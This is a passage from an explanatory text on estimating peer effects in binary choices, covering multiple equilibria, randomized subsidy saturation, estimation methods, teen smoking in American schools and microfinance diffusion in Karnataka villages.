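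Taking differences removes u, but it also removes the common level of the interaction. Suppose each type responds to its own kind with a coefficient of 2 and ignores the other. The differences between the types' coefficients are 2 and −2, the same as if each type responded to its own kind with 3.5 and to the other with 1.5. When both types move together, the total feedback is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so only the second village can have a high and a low equilibrium. In the baseline model, where everybody responds alike, every difference is zero whatever *b* is. The method can help a planner decide whom to subsidise, but it can't estimate the social multiplier.

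Estimating the equation takes one more step, because households respond to expected rates but surveys record actual ones. Volpe splits each group at random and measures expectations by the average choice in one part. The average in the other part serves as an instrument, meaning a variable that moves with the expected rate but not with the measurement error. This works because chance variation in one part is unrelated to chance variation in the other. In Volpe's simulations of the ordinary one-type model, with a true *b* of 2, a standard regression overstated the interaction fivefold in groups of 100 people and twofold in groups of 500. The corrected estimates are unbiased in the long run but noisy. With 250 groups of 30 people, the typical error was several times the true value.

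Volpe applied the method to deworming pills in Kenya and to Project STAR, a trial that randomly assigned kindergarteners in 79 Tennessee schools to classes from 1985. The STAR outcome was whether a child scored in the top half of the state. In mathematics, after removing differences between schools, the effect of boys' expected success was 4.8 larger on boys than on girls (standard error 0.8). The effect of girls' expected success was 4.8 larger on girls than on boys (standard error 1.1).

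These estimates depend on the assumption that a class affects boys and girls equally. Suppose that children ignore each other completely but some teachers are better with boys and others with girls. The difference between the logits of the boys' and girls' rates then includes a teacher effect that does not cancel out. A logit rises 4 times as fast as the rate when the rate is near 50%, and faster further from 50%. The regression would therefore give coefficients of roughly 4 or more on the boys' rate and −4 or less on the girls', which is about what Volpe found. Volpe checked whether the coefficients varied with recorded features of the class, such as poverty and the teacher's experience, and found no sign that they did, but those features did not include a teacher's skill with boys. The same problem would arise in a village where sandy soil matters only to families too poor to line their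 pits.

### Randomising how many people get a subsidy

Researchers can use an experiment to remove the connection between u and take-up instead of making assumptions about it. One lottery decides what share of each village gets a subsidy, and a second decides which households get it. Economists call this share the saturation of the programme.

Randomizing prices across households doesn't solve this problem on its own. In the Kenyan bed-net experiment, researchers drew each household's price at random, from nothing to 300 shillings (about $5.50). They can use these prices to estimate how households respond to price, but the prices covered nearly the same range in every village, so villages differed in take-up mostly for other reasons.

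Suppose a household without a subsidy has *a* = −2, a subsidy adds 2 to its index, and *b* is 2. The lottery gives subsidies to 20% of households in some villages and 80% in others.

| Share subsidised | Village take-up | Among subsidised households | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.1% | 63.7% | 19.2% |
| 80% | 71.9% | 80.8% | 36.3% |

Comparing the last two columns within a village gives the effect of the subsidy with neighbours' behaviour held fixed. Comparing households without a subsidy across the two kinds of village gives *b*. These households face the same price, but their logit is 0.88 higher where more neighbours have subsidies. Village take-up is 43.8 percentage points higher there, so *b* is 0.88 divided by 0.438, or 2.

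Real villages also have their own u, which raises take-up among both groups of households. Because part of take-up comes from u, the researcher can't estimate *b* just by comparing villages by their take-up. But a lottery set the share of subsidies, so on average u is the same in high-share and low-share villages. The researcher can therefore use the share as an instrument for take-up, dividing the difference in logit between the two groups of villages by their difference in take-up to estimate *b*. Once *b* is known, the researcher can subtract *b p* from each village's intercept to see how the villages differ in other ways.

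Even with a lottery, the estimate of *b* depends partly on chance, and each village provides only one observation. If u has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate in this example would typically be off by about 0.7 with eleven villages and by 0.23 with a hundred, even if every village were very large. The Tanore latrine trial, which varied the share of households that won subsidies, had 380 neighbourhoods.

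The calculation gives *b* only if the share affects a household solely through its neighbours' take-up. Krauth's general condition for instruments of this kind is that the variation must be truly exogenous and the group characteristic behind it must have no contextual effect. A lottery makes the variation exogenous, but the share could still have a contextual effect in several ways. Masons may raise their prices when 80% of a village has vouchers, or lower them because they can work on many pits in one trip. A family may take the large number of vouchers as a sign that the charity thinks latrines are important. Families that lost the lottery may resent it, or put off building in the hope of a voucher next year.

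Suppose households ignore one another's choices, so *b* is 0, but the wider programme itself makes latrines more appealing and adds 0.18 to everyone's index in the high-share villages relative to the low-share ones. The calculation would give a *b* of about 0.66, and adding more villages would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The table allows a partial check. The estimate of *b* should be the same for subsidised households as for the others, and in the example it is. If resentment puts off the families that lost the lottery, the two estimates will differ. If masons change their prices for everyone, both estimates will be wrong by the same amount, so the comparison will not reveal the error and the researcher has to ask the masons what they charged.

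## How is the model estimated when a village may have several equilibria?

Several equilibria can make *b* easier to estimate. Suppose two villages have identical households and conditions, but take-up is 5.3% in one and 90.05% in the other. They share the same *a*, so, as in the earlier calculation for a village that jumps between equilibria, dividing the difference in their logits by the difference in their rates gives *b* = 6. Either village's equation then gives *a* = −3.2. If take-up were 5.3% in both villages, their equations would be identical, and any *b* would fit with a suitable *a*.

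Chance matters little here because the rates are so far apart. With 480 households in each village, the estimate of *b* would typically be off by about 0.2. An unrecorded difference in soil between the villages could still bias the estimate.

Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, showed that having several equilibria does not in itself make the parameters harder to identify, though computing them is difficult.

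### Why a likelihood needs a rule

Most researchers estimate choice models by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values of *a* and *b* that make the choices in the survey most probable. To calculate the probability of those choices for a given pair of values, they have to solve *p* = F(*a + b p*). If the equation has three solutions, the same pair gives three different probabilities.

Suppose 432 of a village's 480 households adopted, and the researcher tests the true parameter values, −3.2 and 6. The probability of exactly 432 adopters is about 6% if the village is in its 90.05% equilibrium, and practically zero if it is in the 60.3% or 5.3% equilibrium. A researcher who assumed that villages always settle in their lowest equilibrium would reject the true values.

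One approach is to add a selection rule to the model and estimate it along with *a* and *b*. John Dagsvik and Boyan Jovanovic did this in 1994, when they asked whether the Great Depression was a bad equilibrium. They assumed the economy moved between high and low activity with certain probabilities. If the assumed rule is wrong, the estimate of *b* can be wrong too.

Another way is to leave the rule for selecting an equilibrium open and accept a range of answers. De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, explains this with an example from Jovanovic that also applies to latrines. Suppose two neighbours know each other's costs, which are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each gets a benefit δ, below 1, if both build, and no benefit from building alone. It is therefore always an equilibrium for neither to build. It is also an equilibrium for both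 to build when both costs are below δ, which happens in a share δ² of pairs.

If both neighbours build in 36% of pairs, δ must be at least 0.6, since δ² can't be below 0.36. Any higher δ also fits, because some pairs may stay out even though both would gain by building. Without a rule for which equilibrium is selected, we can conclude only that δ is between 0.6 and 1.

### Three methods that do without one

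A village, unlike a pair of neighbours, is large enough for its own take-up rate to show roughly which equilibrium it is in.

In the two-step method, the researcher first calculates the observed take-up rate in each village, then runs an ordinary logit of each household's choice on its own characteristics, the village's characteristics and that rate. The coefficient on the rate is the estimate of *b*. The researcher never solves the equilibrium equation, so it doesn't matter how many solutions it has.

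In small groups, such as two firms in a market, a group's own rate is too poor a guide to what its members expected, so researchers have to pool groups with the same recorded characteristics. De Paula explains that this works only if all such groups are in the same equilibrium. If half of them expect 5% and half expect 90%, the pooled rate of about 48% is wrong for every group. Pooling can also fail when villages near a road are all at 90% and those further away are all at 5%, because most methods smooth over the jump and estimate rates around 50% that no village has.

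Bisin and colleagues also describe a direct method, which searches over equilibria and parameters together. For each trial pair of parameter values, the researcher finds every equilibrium of a village, calculates the probability of the households' choices at each one, and keeps the highest probability. In the example with 432 adopters, the highest is 6%. The researcher then multiplies the highest probabilities from all the villages together.

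Finding every equilibrium for each set of trial parameter values is slow. The likelihood can also jump, because equilibria appear and disappear as these values change. With *b* = 6 and *a* = −3.43, for example, the high equilibrium no longer exists, so 90% take-up in a village has a probability close to zero. A search routine can get stuck on the wrong side of a jump.

Nested pseudo-likelihood alternates between estimating parameters and updating beliefs. The researcher guesses the take-up rate each household expects, then estimates the coefficients by a logit that treats this guess as correct. The coefficients imply new adoption probabilities, which become the next guess. When the guess stops changing, the beliefs are self-consistent. *Endogenous Treatment Models with Social Interactions* (2024) adapts this approach to a study of exercise and self-esteem, with one set of probabilities for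 the treatment and another for the outcome. The method also suits networks, where a household may have too few contacts to estimate the take-up rate reliably.

If the researcher starts from the observed rates, the first round matches the two-step method, and later rounds can remove some of the chance variation in those rates. Suppose a village of 48 at the 5.3% equilibrium happens to have four latrines, or 8.3%. With *a* and *b* at their true values, the next guesses are 6.3%, 5.6% and 5.4%.

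These updates move away from a tipping point, however. If a village at the 60.3% tipping point happens to have 30 latrines, a take-up rate of 62.5%, the guesses go to 63.4%, 64.7% and eventually 90%. The method is therefore unreliable if some villages are at unstable equilibria. A bad starting guess can also lead to the wrong stable equilibrium, so it is sensible to try several starting guesses.

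### How the methods compare in simulations

Bisin and colleagues used simulated data to compare the two-step method with the direct method and with a likelihood that included a selection rule of the Dagsvik-Jovanovic kind. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in the estimate of *b*, converted to the scale used here. The true *b* was between 4 and 12.

| Simulated data | Rival method | Rival's error | Two-step error |
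|---|---|---|---|
| One population of 20,000 | Direct | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20 populations of 5,000 | Direct | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 300 populations of 200 | Correct selection rule | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 300 populations of 200 | Rule that wrongly excludes the middle equilibrium | 2.99 | 0.32 |

With 20 populations, the direct method did worse than the two-step method, probably because its search sometimes got stuck. In the single population, starting the search from the two-step estimates fixed this problem. Under a different pattern of equilibria across the 20 populations, the two methods were nearly equal, with errors of 0.20 and 0.17. In theory the direct method should be at least as accurate as the two-step method, because it uses the equilibrium condition as well as the observed rates.

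Knowing the correct selection rule cut the error by two-thirds. A mistake about which equilibria were possible made the error about thirty times larger. In another experiment, a mistake about how strongly neighbouring populations resembled each other did almost no harm.

The two-step method typically took less than two minutes per run, the direct method more than two and a half hours, and the likelihood with a selection rule about five to six hours. Computers are much faster now, but the difference would still matter for models with many types of household. The two-step method is the natural first choice when villages are large.

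### The error that remains in a finite village

With 200 people in each population, the two-step estimates of *b* were too high by 0.1 to 0.2 on average. Households respond to the rate they expect, but the researcher sees the actual rate, which depends partly on chance.

The size of this error is easiest to work out for a regression of logit(*p*) on *p* and z, using village rates. Once z has explained what it can, some variation in the rates remains. Let λ be the share of it that reflects real differences in expected take-up, with luck making up the rest. The estimate of *b* is then approximately

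λ*b* + (1 − λ)/(*p*(1 − *p*))

The second term is the false *b* that luck alone produces, and 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) is 6.25 near 20% take-up. If *b* is 3 and luck accounts for half the remaining variation, the estimate is about 4.6, which is above the threshold for multiple equilibria although the true value is below it. If the villages were ten times as large, luck would account for only one-eleventh of the remaining variation and the estimate would be about 3.3. Surveying more villages of the same size does not help, because luck's share, λ, stays the same.

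λ can be small even when villages differ a lot. If z explains expected take-up almost perfectly along a straight line, the only real variation left is the bend in the curve. In one of Volpe's simulations the bias became small only in groups of about 5,000 people.

The random split that Volpe used to compare types of household also corrects this error. Volpe puts two-thirds of each group in part A and one-third in part B, so a village of 48 households would have 32 in part A and 16 in part B. The researcher predicts part A's rate from z and part B's rate, then regresses the logit of part A's rate on z and this prediction.

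A smaller error remains because the logit is a curve. Around 20% take-up, a rate that is too low by chance reduces the logit by more than an equally large error upward raises it, so the average logit is slightly too low. This bias is roughly proportional to one over the number of households, so it is about twice as large for a random 16 of the 32 households in part A as for all 32. The researcher can cancel most of it by doubling the logit for all 32 and subtracting the logit for the 16. Volpe finds that one such correction, or none, is usually enough. If nobody in a part adopts, the logit is infinite, and the researcher has to adjust the rate slightly first.

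Splitting the sample removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. In Volpe's simulations with a true *b* of 2 and groups of 200 people, the ordinary regression was typically off by about 4.7, whether there were 250 groups or 5,000. The split-sample estimate was off by about 2.6 with 250 groups, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 5,000. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those of the ordinary regression almost never did. With Tanore's 380 neighbourhoods of about 48 households, the typical error in this design would be well above the true *b*. A lottery that varied take-up more strongly would reduce this error.

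Splitting each village into two parts works only if households respond to expected take-up and not to each other's actual choices. If families in part A watch families in part B dig, luck in part B affects take-up in part A. Splitting also doesn't correct for unrecorded village effects such as firm soil, which raises take-up in both parts. The method still works when villages are in different equilibria, because the researcher never has to solve for them.

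### Smoking in American schools

Bisin and colleagues applied the two-step method to teenage smoking. They used data on 45 high schools with at least 400 students each from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, which surveyed American students in 1994-95 and recorded who their friends were. In their model, a student's decision to smoke depends on characteristics such as age and grades, on the share of smokers in the school and on the share among the student's friends.

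If the coefficients are assumed to be the same in every school, the estimates are about 2.9 for the school's share and 3.3 for friends' share, again on the scale of *b*. Each is below 4, but the combined effect is 6.2 if smoking rises among friends and in the school together.

To count equilibria, they used a simpler version of the model. It included only school-wide influence and two student characteristics, age and grades, but its coefficients could differ between schools. They solved it for 41 schools, three of which are in the table.

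| School | Estimated *b* | Actual smoking | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 41 | 10.7 | 5.9% | 5.9%, 17.2%, 99.8% |
| No. 56 | 26.0 | 18.7% | 0.2%, 18.4%, 100% |
| No. 72 | 0.6 | 24.4% | 24.8% |

Forty of the 41 schools had more than one equilibrium, and in 35 of those the actual smoking rate matched the middle one. If every school had been at its lowest equilibrium, average smoking would have been 14.3 percentage points lower.

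This result is hard to believe because the middle equilibrium is a tipping point, and 35 schools are unlikely to have all been at tipping points in the same year. At school 56, the slope of the curve at the middle equilibrium is about 3.9, so if students expected one point more smoking than the equilibrium rate, smoking would rise by almost four points. When Bisin and colleagues simulated the school over time, with friends' influence included, smoking fell to almost nothing if it started below about 17%, and otherwise spread to everyone.

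The estimates of *b* are probably too high. In this version, each school has its own *b*, but all schools share the same constant, and the model has no term for unrecorded school effects. If a school has few smokers because its teachers are strict, its *b* has to account for most of the difference. A close match between a school's actual smoking rate and one of its equilibria is also weak evidence for the model, because the school's *b* can adjust to produce the match.

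Bisin and colleagues deliberately left out sorting and shared conditions, and they warn against taking the policy simulations literally. They also suspect that some of the school-wide influence they measured reflects the area around the school. The study shows the method is practical but doesn't establish that American schools had several smoking equilibria.

### Testing for several equilibria

De Paula and Xun Tang developed a test for multiple equilibria in 2012 that does not require estimating *a* or *b*. It assumes that households' tastes are independent. If all villages with the same recorded characteristics are in the same equilibrium, knowing that one household has a latrine does not help predict whether another household in the village has one.

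Suppose instead that half the villages are at 5.3% and half at 90.05%. If one household has a latrine, the village is probably at the high equilibrium, and the probability that another household there has one is 85%. If the first household has none, the probability is only 13%. In de Paula's account of the result, choices within a group are correlated exactly when the data contain several equilibria, and the correlation has the same sign as the interaction. The two hamlets that dislike each other would show a negative correlation, because a latrine in one makes a latrine in the other less likely.

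Andrew Sweeting used similar reasoning to study whether radio stations try to play commercials at the same time. If stations in some cities settle on one time slot and stations in other cities settle on another, the number of stations using a given slot varies more between cities than it would if stations chose independently.

Unrecorded shared conditions also make neighbours' choices correlated. Suppose *b* is zero and take-up is around 20%, but the village effect u has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the choices of two households in the same village is then about 0.04. With data on 380 neighbourhoods of 48, a researcher would easily detect this correlation and wrongly conclude that there were several equilibria. The test works best where the researcher has good reason to think the recorded characteristics cover everything the households share.

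The test also finds only the equilibria that villages have reached. If every village in the survey has always been at 5%, their households' choices are uncorrelated and their take-up rates form a single cluster, even if 90% is also an equilibrium. Conversely, two clusters can appear when each village has only one equilibrium, as in the earlier example of villages on sand and clay.

A researcher can look for equilibria that a village has not reached by estimating *a* and *b* and solving the equation, but small errors in the estimates can change the number of solutions. With *b* = 6, a village has three equilibria only if *a* is between −3.42 and −2.58. If *a* is estimated at −3.2 and could be off by 0.3, the village could have one equilibrium or three. Maximilian Kasy has proposed a way to calculate a margin of error for the number of equilibria.

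### Forecasts still need a rule

Suppose the researcher has estimated *a* = −3.2 and *b* = 6 correctly for a village at 5.3% take-up, and a charity asks what a permanent subsidy worth 0.3 would do. The equation *p* = F(−2.9 + 6*p*) has solutions at 8%, 45% and 94%, so the answer depends on what households expect as well as on *a* and *b*. If they go on expecting roughly last year's rate, take-up will rise to 8%. If the charity launches the subsidy at a meeting that convinces everyone that most of the village will build, take-up could reach 94%.

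The researcher could estimate a selection rule from past data and apply it to the new policy, but de Paula warns that the policy may change how villagers settle on an equilibrium, as a launch meeting does. For a small price change, it seems reasonable to assume that a village stays near its present equilibrium. A large change can remove the need for a selection rule. For example, a subsidy worth 0.8 leaves only the equilibrium at 97%, although the charity still won't know from the forecast how long the village will take to get there. For changes in between, the forecast should include both stable outcomes. Bhattacharya and colleagues could give a single forecast for each bed-net subsidy because they assumed an interaction too weak to produce several equilibria.

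A further problem is that forecasts of what would happen if people influenced each other less depend on how the researcher codes the choice. Bisin and colleagues estimate that smoking would be about 70 percentage points higher if students ignored their schoolmates. They code smoking as 1 and not smoking as −1, so a student who ignores schoolmates behaves like one who expects half of them to smoke. At school 56, that student's index is *a + b*/2, or about 6.7, and nearly everyone would smoke.

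If smoking is coded 1 and not smoking 0, a student who ignores schoolmates behaves like one who expects none of them to smoke. If all students at school 56 ignored their schoolmates, the index would be *a*, or about −6.3, and only about 0.2% would smoke. The two codings fit the survey equally well, but their predictions also differ for smaller changes. Weakening the interaction by 5% at school 41 reduces smoking from 5.9% to about 5.5% under the 0/1 coding, but leaves only the equilibrium at 99.8% under the other. Before forecasting the effect of an anti-smoking programme, a researcher has to decide whether a student who stops caring about schoolmates becomes more or less willing to smoke.

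## What has been found about microfinance take-up?

Much of what economists know about how neighbours influence borrowing comes from one set of villages in Karnataka, in southern India. Researchers mapped who knew whom before a lender arrived, then tracked who took a loan. Several teams have since analysed the same households and reached different conclusions about why neighbours behave alike.

### The Karnataka villages

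Bharatha Swamukti Samsthe (BSS), a lender based in Bangalore, planned to start work in 75 villages and gave the list to Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, who surveyed all 75 in 2006, six months before BSS entered any of them (*The Diffusion of Microfinance*, 2013). They took a census of every household and interviewed adults in about 46% of households about their contacts. The questions covered 12 kinds of tie, such as whose homes people visit, who would lend them money or kerosene, and with whom they pray. BSS began lending in 2007. By early 2011 it had entered 43 of the villages, and it told the researchers which villagers had joined.

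An earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2012), describes the loans. Women aged 18 to 57 borrowed in groups of five and were jointly liable for their group's debts. A first loan was about 10,000 rupees, repaid in 50 weekly instalments at an annual interest rate of about 28%. Only one member of a household could join. The villages had almost no experience of microfinance and little formal credit.

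In every village, BSS staff publicised the loans by inviting "leaders" (mostly teachers, shopkeepers and heads of savings groups) to a private meeting and asking them to tell others. About 12% of households included a leader. BSS chose leaders by occupation, without knowing how well connected they were, so they were more central to the social network in some villages than in others.

### More variation than chance would produce

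The villages that BSS entered had 223 households on average. According to the *Supplementary Materials for The Diffusion of Microfinance* (2013), average take-up among households without a leader was 18.5%, with a standard deviation across villages of 8.4 percentage points. If each household had joined independently with a probability of 18.5%, the standard deviation would have been √(0.185 × 0.815 / 223), or about 2.6 points, so chance explains only about a tenth of the variance across villages.

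Neighbours' influence could explain the excess variation, but so could ordinary differences between villages. Near 18.5% take-up, small increases in the payoff index raise take-up by about 15 percentage points per unit. An unobserved village effect with a standard deviation of 0.53 would therefore produce all the excess variation even if *b* were zero. If *b* were 3, the social multiplier would be about 1.8, and a village effect about half as large would be enough. The survey also recorded some differences between villages. For example, about 21% of households had a member in a savings group, with a standard deviation across villages of 8 points.

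The excess variation is not a sign of several equilibria either. In the baseline model with the logit curve, a village's high equilibrium is always above 50% and its low one below. Given the average and the spread, at most two of the 43 villages can have had take-up above 50%, because three would have pushed the standard deviation past the observed 8.4 points. This limit is somewhat too strict, since some households had no eligible woman and could not join. So these villages do not include many pairs like the 5% and 90% villages of the earlier examples, which would have made *b* easy to estimate.

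### News of the loan, or the example of the borrowers?

Households that know each other tend to make the same choice about whether to borrow. *Measuring the Graph Concordance of Locally Dependent Observations* (2015) found this positive association under every definition of the network it used, without assuming anything about the cause. Banerjee and colleagues wanted to know whether borrowers persuade their neighbours to borrow or only tell them that the loans exist.

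In Banerjee and colleagues' model, each period lasts four months. The lender, BSS, first tells the leaders about the loans, and they decide whether to join. In each later period, every informed household tells each of its neighbours with probability qP if it has joined and qN if it has not. A household decides only once, when it first hears. The log-odds that it joins are the sum of a term for its own characteristics, such as rooms, beds and electricity, and λ times the share of its informants who have joined. Banerjee and colleagues call λ the endorsement effect. It covers every influence informants have beyond passing on the news, including imitation, complementarity, and the opposite effect, where a household no longer needs a loan because a neighbour shares hers.

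The two channels can be told apart because they work differently for households with many informants. The table adapts an example from Banerjee and colleagues in which qN is 0.05, qP is 0.35, and an informed household with no borrowing friends has a 22% probability of joining.

| A household's leader friends | Chance of hearing in seven periods | Chance of joining if λ = 0 | Chance of joining if λ = 0.5 |
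|---|---|---|---|
| One, who borrows | 95% | 21% | 30% |
| One, who does not | 30% | 7% | 7% |
| Four, who all borrow | 100% | 22% | 32% |
| Four, none of whom borrows | 76% | 17% | 17% |

When borrowers only pass on news (λ = 0), having friends who borrow makes a difference of 14 points for a household with one leader friend, but only 5 points for a household with four, which would probably hear the news anyway. When borrowers also persuade (λ = 0.5), having friends who borrow still makes a difference of about 10 points among households that have certainly heard.

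The λ = 0 column also shows how the spread of information can be mistaken for social influence. The logits of 21% and 7% differ by about 1.3, so a researcher who assumed that everyone knew about the loans would estimate an interaction coefficient of that size, even though no household in that column cares what its friends do.

To estimate the model, Banerjee and colleagues first measured how household characteristics affected joining among the nearly 1,140 leaders, who should all have known about the loans. They then simulated how news spread through each village for many combinations of qN, qP and λ, and kept the combination that best matched features of the real data, such as how often the neighbours of a borrowing leader joined.

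With λ fixed at zero, the estimated chance that an informed household passed on the news in any period was 0.05 for non-borrowers (qN) and 0.35 for borrowers (qP). Non-borrowers still mattered because there were so many of them. In a simulation in which they stayed silent, take-up fell from 20% to 14%. When the researchers let λ vary, the estimate was −0.20 with a standard error of 0.15, and giving more weight to better-connected neighbours made it slightly more negative. Once a household had heard, its neighbours' choices had little effect on its own, and if anything discouraged it from borrowing.

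This λ is on the same scale as *b*, but it measures the influence of a household's informants rather than the whole village. Even the top of its margin of error is about 0.1, far below the threshold of 4 for multiple equilibria. Banerjee and colleagues searched only values between −1 and 1, so they could not have found an interaction that strong, but their best-fitting values were well inside those limits.

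### How far to trust the test

Neighbours who share an occupation may need loans at the same time. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this would push λ upwards, but they did not find a positive λ. Shared needs could still distort qP and qN, so they also tested the model against the growth of take-up over time, which they had not used in the estimation. Where simulated take-up rose by one point, actual take-up rose by 0.65 points (standard error 0.26) after allowing for village characteristics. Without that allowance, the figure was 0.92 (standard error 0.61), which could be chance. They had to leave out 11 villages because the model never reached the take-up those villages had in the first four months.

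As a check, Banerjee and colleagues also fitted the model in the 2012 version to tiled roofs, which 32% of households had and which people know about without being told by neighbours. The estimates of qN and qP were 0.90 and 0.80, which implies that practically everyone was informed. The method therefore did not falsely detect a slow spread of news, which makes the result for loans more believable.

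Take-up could still be self-fulfilling even if λ is low, because the test compares households in the same network whose informants made different choices. If everyone in a village expected few people to borrow, that expectation would discourage all its households equally, and the comparison would not detect it.

Banerjee and colleagues considered whether households hold back until others join. They thought this unrealistic because it takes a year or two to see whether a neighbour repaid and benefited, while most borrowers joined within the first year. Their argument counts against households waiting to learn from others' results, but it does not apply to the Brock-Durlauf model, in which households do not wait.

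### Who heard first

The study's strongest evidence that news mattered came from comparing villages by how central their leaders were in the network. Banerjee and colleagues defined a household's diffusion centrality as the expected number of times villagers would hear about the loans if the news started with that household and travelled along the network for a limited number of rounds. Take-up was 10.7 percentage points higher in villages where the leaders' average diffusion centrality was at the 90th percentile than in villages at the 10th. The leaders' number of direct contacts did not predict take-up. Their diffusion centrality was largely unrelated to a village's savings, caste make-up or savings groups, though it tended to be lower in larger villages.

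In the supplement, diffusion centrality alone accounts for about 24% of the variance in take-up between villages, more than twice the share that chance explains. A researcher without network data would have attributed this variation to unobserved village effects or to neighbours' influence.

When borrowers spread news of microfinance more readily than others do, borrowing reinforces itself, because more borrowers inform more households, some of which then borrow. A village can therefore have few borrowers even if nobody cares what the neighbours do. A loudspeaker van would help if people have not heard about the loans, but people who have heard and expect nobody to join need a reason to change their expectations.

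### Borrowing as an equilibrium choice

Other economists assume instead that every household knows about the loans and responds to what it expects its contacts to do. Lambotte's *Peer Effects in Binary Outcomes* (2025) separates two reasons for responding. Complementarity depends on how many of a household's contacts borrow, as when each one is a possible partner in a loan group. Conformity, the cost of departing from what most contacts do, depends on the share who borrow. If θ₁ measures complementarity and θ₂ conformity, a household with *d* contacts has an interaction coefficient of θ₁*d* + θ₂, which takes the place of *b*.

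Chadha applied a version of this model to 6,733 households in the 29 of 43 villages where the census recorded each household's caste. Take-up there was 17.4%. Two households counted as linked if members of either visited the other. Households had an average of 5.75 contacts, and 9.3% had none.

Chadha also estimated how households combine their contacts' choices, instead of assuming that they respond to the average. If a household thinks contact *j* will borrow with probability *pⱼ*, the social norm it responds to is

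(average of *pⱼ*^β)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the norm is the ordinary average of the contacts' probabilities of borrowing. As β grows, the norm approaches the highest of those probabilities, and as β becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest. For a household with two contacts, whose probabilities are 10% and 50%, the norm is 30% if β is 1, 36% if β is 2 and close to 50% if β is very large.

| Estimate for all 29 villages | Average norm (β = 1) | Estimated norm |
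|---|---|---|
| Complementarity, θ₁ | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.05 (0.02) |
| Conformity, θ₂ | 1.54 (0.50) | 2.06 (0.45) |
| Interaction coefficient with 5.75 contacts | 2.57 | 2.37 |

Chadha's estimate of β is 491.5, so households seem to follow whichever contact is most likely to borrow. A statistical test rejects the alternative that they follow the average of their contacts (*p* = 0.03). Assuming the average norm would more than triple the estimated complementarity and reduce estimated conformity by about a quarter, but their combined coefficient would barely change. Under either norm, it is well below 4, the threshold for multiple equilibria in the baseline model. With a coefficient of about 2.6 and take-up of 17.4%, the baseline formula gives a social multiplier of about 1.6.

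Chadha's result contradicts the conclusion that endorsement does not matter, but the two studies rest on opposite assumptions and neither tests its own against the other's. Chadha assumes that households know about the loans, so any effect of hearing about them from a neighbour ends up in θ₁ and θ₂. Even the shape of the norm could come from the spread of news, because a household that only needs to hear about the loans once would look as if it were copying its keenest friend. Among households with at least four contacts, Chadha finds that the first borrowing neighbour raises the odds of borrowing most and that each further one adds less. In the diffusion model, one borrowing neighbour has a 95% chance of informing a household within seven periods, so a second adds very little.

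### What the estimates depend on

The exact estimate of β, 491.5, means little, because very different values of β predict almost the same norm. With contacts at 10% and 50%, the norm is 49.3% when β is 50 and 49.9% when β is 491, and a survey of this size could not tell these apart. Chadha reports that the fit stops improving noticeably as β grows, and treats the result as evidence that β is large rather than as a measurement of it. In Chadha's simulations, standard errors were too small in cases like this one, so the margins of error in the table are probably too narrow.

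The estimate of conformity also depends on how the model handles the 628 households without contacts, which borrow less than others. When Chadha gives these households a separate constant, conformity is 2.06. Without that constant, conformity is −0.73, and β moves to the opposite extreme, where households follow their least willing contact. This happens because conformity also lowers the index of every connected household by θ₂/2, so a negative θ₂ can account for the lower borrowing of isolated households. Lambotte's estimate of conformity changes sign in the same way without a correction for people choosing their friends. Chadha suspects that this correction mostly picks up the difference between connected and isolated households. Isolated households would also be the last to hear about a loan, so their constant may partly measure a lack of information.

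The shape of the norm is even less certain when the villages are split by how mixed they are by caste and how rich they are. Chadha divided them into four groups this way twice, measuring wealth first by beds and then by latrines.

| Villages | β, wealth measured by beds | β, wealth measured by latrines |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed caste, poorer | −83 | −1.0 |
| Mixed caste, richer | 492 | −283 |
| Uniform caste, poorer | −297 | −4.1 |
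| Uniform caste, richer | 788 | 2.0 |

When wealth is measured by beds, households in richer villages follow their keenest contact and those in poorer villages their most reluctant one. Chadha suggests that a loan is less risky for richer families, so one borrowing neighbour is enough to reassure them, while poorer families want to see many. The pattern, though plausible, does not hold when wealth is measured by latrines, because the richer mixed-caste villages then follow their most reluctant contact. The test rejects the average norm at the 5% level in only one of the eight groups, the poorer uniform-caste villages under the latrine measure. If the eight tests were independent, chance would produce at least one such rejection about a third of the time. The simulations show that the test rarely detects a norm set by the most reluctant contact, so the other results for the poorer villages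 are weak evidence either way.

Conformity is equally unsettled. It is weaker in poorer villages when wealth means beds and stronger when it means latrines.

### Whom to subsidise

The shape of the norm affects which households a lender should pay to attract more borrowers and how far take-up rises. Chadha gave a planner a fixed budget of 100 index units to divide among the 6,733 households. Under the average norm, the best plan pays 132 households and raises predicted take-up from 17.4% to 19.3%. Under the estimated norm, it pays 77 households and raises take-up to 28.2%. Only 19 households are in both plans. Leaders' households make up 62% of those paid only under the estimated norm, compared with 12% of those paid only under the average norm.

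Leaders are better targets for a subsidy because they borrow more often (23.9% against 16.5%) and have more contacts. If households follow the contact most likely to borrow, subsidizing a leader with 16 contacts can change the norm for all 16 at once. If the subsidy raises the leader's probability of borrowing by 50 percentage points, the index rises by about 1.2 for any contact who was already following that leader, and that contact may then set the norm for others.

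The forecast of 28.2% should be treated with caution because almost all of the predicted increase comes from this chain. With everyone's expectations about their contacts held fixed, either plan would raise take-up by only about a third of a point. The chain multiplies this by about 30 under the estimated norm and by about 6 under the average one. In the richer mixed-caste villages, the recommended plan depends on how wealth is measured, because the two measures disagree about β. With a budget of 20 units, the planner pays 15 well-connected households, 40% of them leaders, if wealth is measured by beds. If it is measured by latrines, the planner spreads the money over 93 households, only 3% of them leaders.

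Both research programmes recommend starting with well-placed leaders, but for different reasons. In the diffusion model, the lender only has to hold a meeting to tell the leaders about the loans, whereas in Chadha's model it has to pay them to borrow.

### Other estimates from the same villages

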